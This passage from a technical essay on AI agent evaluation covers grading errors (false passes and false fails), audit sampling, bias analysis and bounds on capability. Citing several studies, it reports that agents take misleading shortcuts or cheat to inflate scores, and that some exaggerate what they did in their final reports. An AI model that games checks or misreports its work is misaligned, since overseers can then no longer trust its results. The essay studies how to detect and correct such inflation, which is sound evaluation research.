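Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the model's work went from bad to good on 8 of the 100 tasks and from good to bad on 2. The standard error of the 6-point improvement is 3.1 points, compared with 7.0 if each set-up had used its own random sample of 100 tasks. Even an error of 3.1 points is too large to rule out chance, so a real experiment would need several hundred tasks.

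Those tasks also have to be reasonably independent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. In 18.8% of simulations, an analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a difference between systems that did not exist. Grouping the tasks by project cut this rate to 3.5%.

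Two set-ups are not enough to estimate a correlation, since two points always lie on a straight line. The evaluator should report the changes in D and U for each choice, and calculate a correlation only over a stated collection of set-ups.

### Sampling both passes and failures

Auditing every run is rarely practical, but an evaluator can audit a random sample. Suppose the high-effort set-up produces 1,000 runs, with 620 passes and 380 failures, and the evaluator audits 60 of each at random, finding 9 false passes and 8 false fails. Across all 1,000 runs, false passes then add an estimated 9/60 × 62 = 9.3 percentage points to the score, and false fails subtract 8/60 × 38 = 5.1 points. The net grading error is +4.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.

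The sample has to include both passes and failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the checker had rejected a valid result or because the task was broken. The rate ranged from zero on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others. They point out that a sample of failures can't be used to estimate false passes.

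Auditing only the runs on which two graders disagree can miss errors that both graders make. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, two graders disagreed on 268 of 3,759 runs and both marked 2,256 as failed. A person audited 30 of those 2,256 runs and passed three. If that 10% holds for the whole group, it contains about 226 false fails, nearly as many as there were disagreements. With only 30 audited runs, the true number could be anywhere from about 80 to 580.

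Choosing hard cases also distorts the result. It helps an evaluator find faults, but not estimate how common they are. In an audit that Crayton deliberately filled with hard cases, the rater agreed with 67% of the scorer's positive labels for the neutral prompt, compared with 96% in a balanced audit.

An evaluator can audit some kinds of run more often than others, as long as every run has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. An audited run that had a 1 in 10 chance then counts ten times. Ameur and colleagues combine this weighting with a prediction for every run, and their estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor. In simulations, auditing a random 12% of runs left an average error of about 2 points, while correcting the scores with error rates measured on 4,800 other labelled runs left an error of 7.7 points. Choosing the best runs to audit added little, because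 the variance of plain random sampling was only about 8% above the ideal.

The evaluator should also fix the audit's size in advance. In another of their simulations, the evaluator recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, and the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of cases. An evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will therefore be wrong too often, unless the interval allows for repeated checks.

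### When the auditors are wrong

If the auditors misjudge 5% of good work and 5% of bad work, they would report 11.2 false passes instead of 9 in the high-effort set-up, and 6.4 false fails instead of 5. Both figures are too high because correct grades far outnumber wrong ones, so mistakenly reversing even a few correct grades adds a lot to the error counts. With low effort, the auditors would report 6.1 false passes instead of 4. The reported rise in false passes from low to high effort would be 5.1, close to the true rise of 5.

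The comparison is less reliable if the auditors judge the two set-ups by different standards. Suppose accurate auditors judge the low-effort runs, and stricter auditors, who reject 10% of good work, judge the high-effort runs. False passes would then seem to rise from 4 to 14.3. The same people should therefore judge both set-ups, without knowing which is which.

Auditors may also make the same mistakes as the grader, especially if both are language models, and the audit will miss any false passes that both accept. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, concludes that analysts have to allow for such dependence. Ameur and colleagues estimated success rates from three automatic judges without any human labels. As the judges' mistakes became more closely related, the average error of these estimates rose from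 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the error from a random human audit of 10% of runs stayed below 1 point.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* evaluated software that looks for strokes in brain scans, using radiologists' readings as the standard. Because the radiologists could also be wrong, the researchers recalculated the software's accuracy for nine combinations of radiologist sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator can do the same with auditors' error rates to show how much audit error matters.

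### A lower bound that needs no netting

Rearranging S = C − D + U gives C = S − U + D. Since D can't be negative,

C ≥ S − U.

So a score with the false passes removed is a lower bound on capability, regardless of how large D is or how the two errors are related. In the example, the bound is 46 from the low-effort runs and 53 from the high-effort ones. The capability is the same in both cases, so the evaluator can use the higher figure. Adding the five pieces of good work that the grader wrongly rejected raises the bound to 58.

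An evaluator who audits only a sample needs an upper limit on U. If 9 of 60 audited passes are false, the share among all passes is probably no higher than 24% (a one-sided 95% limit). At that limit, false passes account for 15 of the 62 points scored, so the capability is probably at least 47.

Removing too many passes makes the bound lower than necessary but still valid. The evaluator can therefore treat every doubtful pass as false, as METR's standard method does with cheating. A false pass that the audit misses makes the bound invalid.

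Sediqin and colleagues counted a recorded pass only if the benchmark's grader would give the same result again, the answer came from real computation, the agent's final report was true, and the result was stable over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had passed 20 of 50 tasks, but only 8 of those passes met all four conditions. This lowers the bound from 40% to 16%, which is probably too low, because an agent can do a task properly and then exaggerate in its report.

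Even this filter doesn't guarantee a lower bound. To test the second check, the researchers inserted correct answers into runs where the agent had done none of the work needed to reach them. The check flagged 36 of 38 such runs when the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had simply written it out.

### Why an upper bound is harder

An upper bound needs a limit on D, and auditing existing runs can't provide one. In the high-effort set-up, D is 12. Five of those tasks are false fails, which auditors can find by reading the failed runs. The model failed the other seven in this set-up but could do them in a better one, and auditors can't tell these from tasks it can't do at all. From the audit alone, the capability could be anywhere from 58 to 91, because the model might be able to do all 33 tasks on which the grader rightly rejected its work.

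Ameur and colleagues get a similar result when the evaluator has no labelled runs for checking the grader on some tasks. In their example, 20% of the tasks lack such runs, so the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. An estimate that assumed the grader was equally accurate on long and short runs was 43.1%, below both that range and the true rate of 52.5%.

Evaluators can collect evidence that D is small by showing that larger budgets have stopped helping, as METR did for Codex-Max, or by trying other scaffolds and fine-tuning. But a set-up that nobody has tried may still do much better, so a limit on D is a judgment about untried set-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gained 36 points on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold alone.

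### Varying both errors together

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study a disease with imperfect records, and they use quantitative bias analysis to address it. The researcher writes down how the errors affect the result, chooses plausible values for them, and recalculates. As *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* explains, these values can't come from the study's own data, so researchers usually take them from outside sources such as validation studies.

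*Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) describes several kinds of bias analysis. The simplest uses one fixed value for each error. A multidimensional analysis tries many combinations of values, such as different pairs of sensitivity and specificity. A probabilistic analysis gives the errors a joint distribution and draws values from it thousands of times.

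The results can change a policy decision. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked magnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia. Combined in the usual way, they suggested that exposure multiplied the risk by 1.3 to 2.3, and some groups called for power lines to be moved. A probabilistic bias analysis gave a much wider range, which could easily include no effect.

Lash and colleagues warn against treating related error rates as independent. In a study that asks people with and without a disease about past exposure to a chemical, a questionnaire that misses many exposed people in one group probably misses many in the other. An analysis that draws the two rates independently will include unlikely pairs, such as 95% detection in one group and 60% in the other, and may mislead more than the uncorrected result. The *probsens* function in the R package *episensr* lets the user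 set the correlation between the two groups' sensitivities and between their specificities.

These correlations are between errors of the same kind in two groups, as when one grader marks two models. For D and U in a single test, the evaluator needs the correlation between opposite errors. Whether that correlation is positive or negative depends on what makes the errors uncertain.

Suppose a model scores 62, and the developer must add safeguards if its capability is above 70. The evaluator thinks D is between 6 and 18 and U is between 4 and 14. The table gives the capability, 62 + D − U, for nine pairs of D and U values.

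| | U = 4 | U = 9 | U = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 6 | 64 | 59 | 54 |
| D = 12 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| D = 18 | 76 | 71 | 66 |

The capability is above 70 in the two pairs where D exceeds U by more than 8. Whether those pairs are plausible depends on why the evaluator is unsure. If the evaluator is unsure how much the budget let the model do, a large D goes with a small U. The plausible pairs then run from the bottom left of the table to the top right, and the capability could be anything from 54 to 76. If the evaluator is unsure how many tasks are badly written, D and U are large together or small together. The plausible pairs then run from the top left to the bottom right, and the capability is between 64 and 66. The ranges for D and U are the same in both cases, but only in the second can the evaluator conclude that the model is below the threshold.

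An evaluator who doesn't know the source of the doubt has to consider every pair, as with the bounds for an unknown correlation. The developer can skip the safeguards only if no plausible pair crosses the threshold. If some do, the table shows what further evidence would settle the matter. Here, showing that D is at most 12 would be enough, provided that U is at least 4.

Ameur and colleagues apply the same rule to rankings, placing one agent above another only if its lowest plausible ability exceeds the other's highest. In 1,000 runs of a simulation with slightly off-centre ranges, the resulting sets of possible ranks always contained the true ones, but rankings based on the middle of each range never matched the true order.

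Lash and colleagues also warn that researchers who choose which biases to study by their expected direction will study "a biased set of biases". Searching only failures or only passes has this weakness. They also advise correcting errors in the reverse of the order in which they arose. In an agent test, the set-up affects the work before the grader sees it, so the evaluator should correct the grading first and then allow for poor elicitation.

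Evaluators can abuse this kind of analysis by picking ranges that keep every pair below the threshold. Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, warn that researchers' unfamiliarity with the method leaves room for misuse, most of it probably unintentional. Evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing the ranges before they see the score and publishing the whole table.

### Does one error usually dominate?

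If one error is much larger than the other, their relation may hardly matter. Suppose the evaluator's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 8 points for D and 1 point for U. The net error then has a standard deviation of 8.1 points if the two are independent, and between 7 and 9 points whatever their correlation, so the objection is right in such cases.

But the evaluator has to know which error dominates, and this varies between benchmarks. On the airline tasks of τ-Bench, faulty tasks hid about half of what agents could do reliably. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found misleading shortcuts in about two thirds of the runs they audited on both Frontier Science and AutoLab, a set of research and optimisation tasks. On the other 14 sets of runs they found them in at most 22%, and in five sets they found none. (Some sets contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so these are not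 rates for whole benchmarks.)

The relative size of the two errors also changes as elicitation improves. In the worked example, D is almost five times as large as U with low effort, but only a third larger with high effort. An evaluator who works hard to reduce the larger error may end up with two errors of similar size.

The smaller error can be the more uncertain one. Suppose D is about 20 points with a standard deviation of 2, and U is about 5 points with a standard deviation of 4. U then contributes more of the uncertainty in the net error, whose standard deviation could be anywhere from 2 to 6 points, depending on how D and U are correlated.

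The objection is stronger for rankings of similar agents. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. The ranking of these agents was too easily changed for the correction to show much about which was better.

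### What an audit costs

*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, concludes that finding false fails takes both expertise and time. The people who wrote each task examined three runs by GPT-6 Astra and explained what had gone wrong, and reviewers then checked their reports against the logs. An evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more tasks or more runs than on audits.

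*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that adding tasks reduces random variation but not systematic grading error. If a grader adds 4 points to a score, it will still do so after the evaluator doubles the number of tasks. Lash and colleagues likewise say that validating part of the data often improves research more than spending the same money on a larger sample. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar case for reading logs, because a judge reads each log a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing history at every step of a new run.

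However, a small audit may not be worth the effort. The audit of 120 runs had a standard error of about 3 points, so correcting the score with it helps only if the net grading error is larger than that. In the example, the error was 4 points, which barely justifies the work. Crayton tried to correct one comparison using 48 audited replies per prompt and got a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

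Measuring how the errors change takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in U from 4 to 9 points, the evaluator would need to audit about 200 passes in each set-up, if the two samples are independent. Crayton's paired comparison used 2,400 ratings, all by language models, which keeps the cost down but doesn't establish whether the ratings were correct.

Some checks can be reused with little extra code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests a benchmark's scaffold and scorer together, using about 1,000 lines of shared code and between 111 and 196 more for each new benchmark. It found that switching between the scaffolds supplied with τ-Bench changed results by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could reserve the full human audit for scores close to a threshold, where a few points can change the decision.

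### Proposals for checking recorded scores

Several recent proposals check scores that benchmarks have already recorded. After Sediqin and colleagues applied four checks, 19 of 84 passes remained on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench. They looked for grading mistakes in both directions by rerunning the grader, which changed between two and nine of each model's recorded passes to failures and one or two of its failures to passes. But they used the benchmark's own grader, so a test that wrongly rejects good work will usually reject it again. The method therefore finds much more of U than of D.

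Errors due to luck did cancel in their repeated runs. Recorded passes tended to score lower when the agent tried again, and recorded failures tended to score higher, so the average change over all tasks was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Luck cancels because the amounts by which single runs land above and below the agent's average balance out over many runs. Letting these errors offset each other is reasonable if the aim is to measure average performance, but the same argument doesn't cover cheating or a poor scaffold.

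Shao and colleagues measure inflation by comparing a score obtained through a shortcut with a score on the same task without it. In the five cases with such a comparison, the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases were selected because they involve inflation, so they show how large U can be on a task but not how large it usually is. The comparison does not estimate D.

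Another approach is to leave some results undecided. *AgentEval* (2026) labels each run as passed, failed or undecided, and reports a range instead of a single score. If 50 runs clearly passed, 40 clearly failed and the records don't show whether the other 10 passed, the pass rate is between 50% and 60%. This range reflects uncertainty about what happened in the runs, but not about what the model might have done with better tools. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) adds that even a verified result may depend on information the agent picked up during the run, so evaluators should check the source of a success separately.

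None of these studies estimates the correlation between D and U across set-ups, and neither do METR's reports on Codex-Max and Sol or the ImpossibleBench study. Crayton's balanced audit has enough data for a rough estimate, but only for grading errors. In 48 replies for each of six prompts, the scorer made 7, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 1 false positives and, in the same order, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0 and 0 false negatives. The correlation between the two is −0.39, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.91 to +0.62, so its sign is uncertain. The estimate is also based on only 22 mistakes, which the scorer made in judging unsupported claims, not capability.
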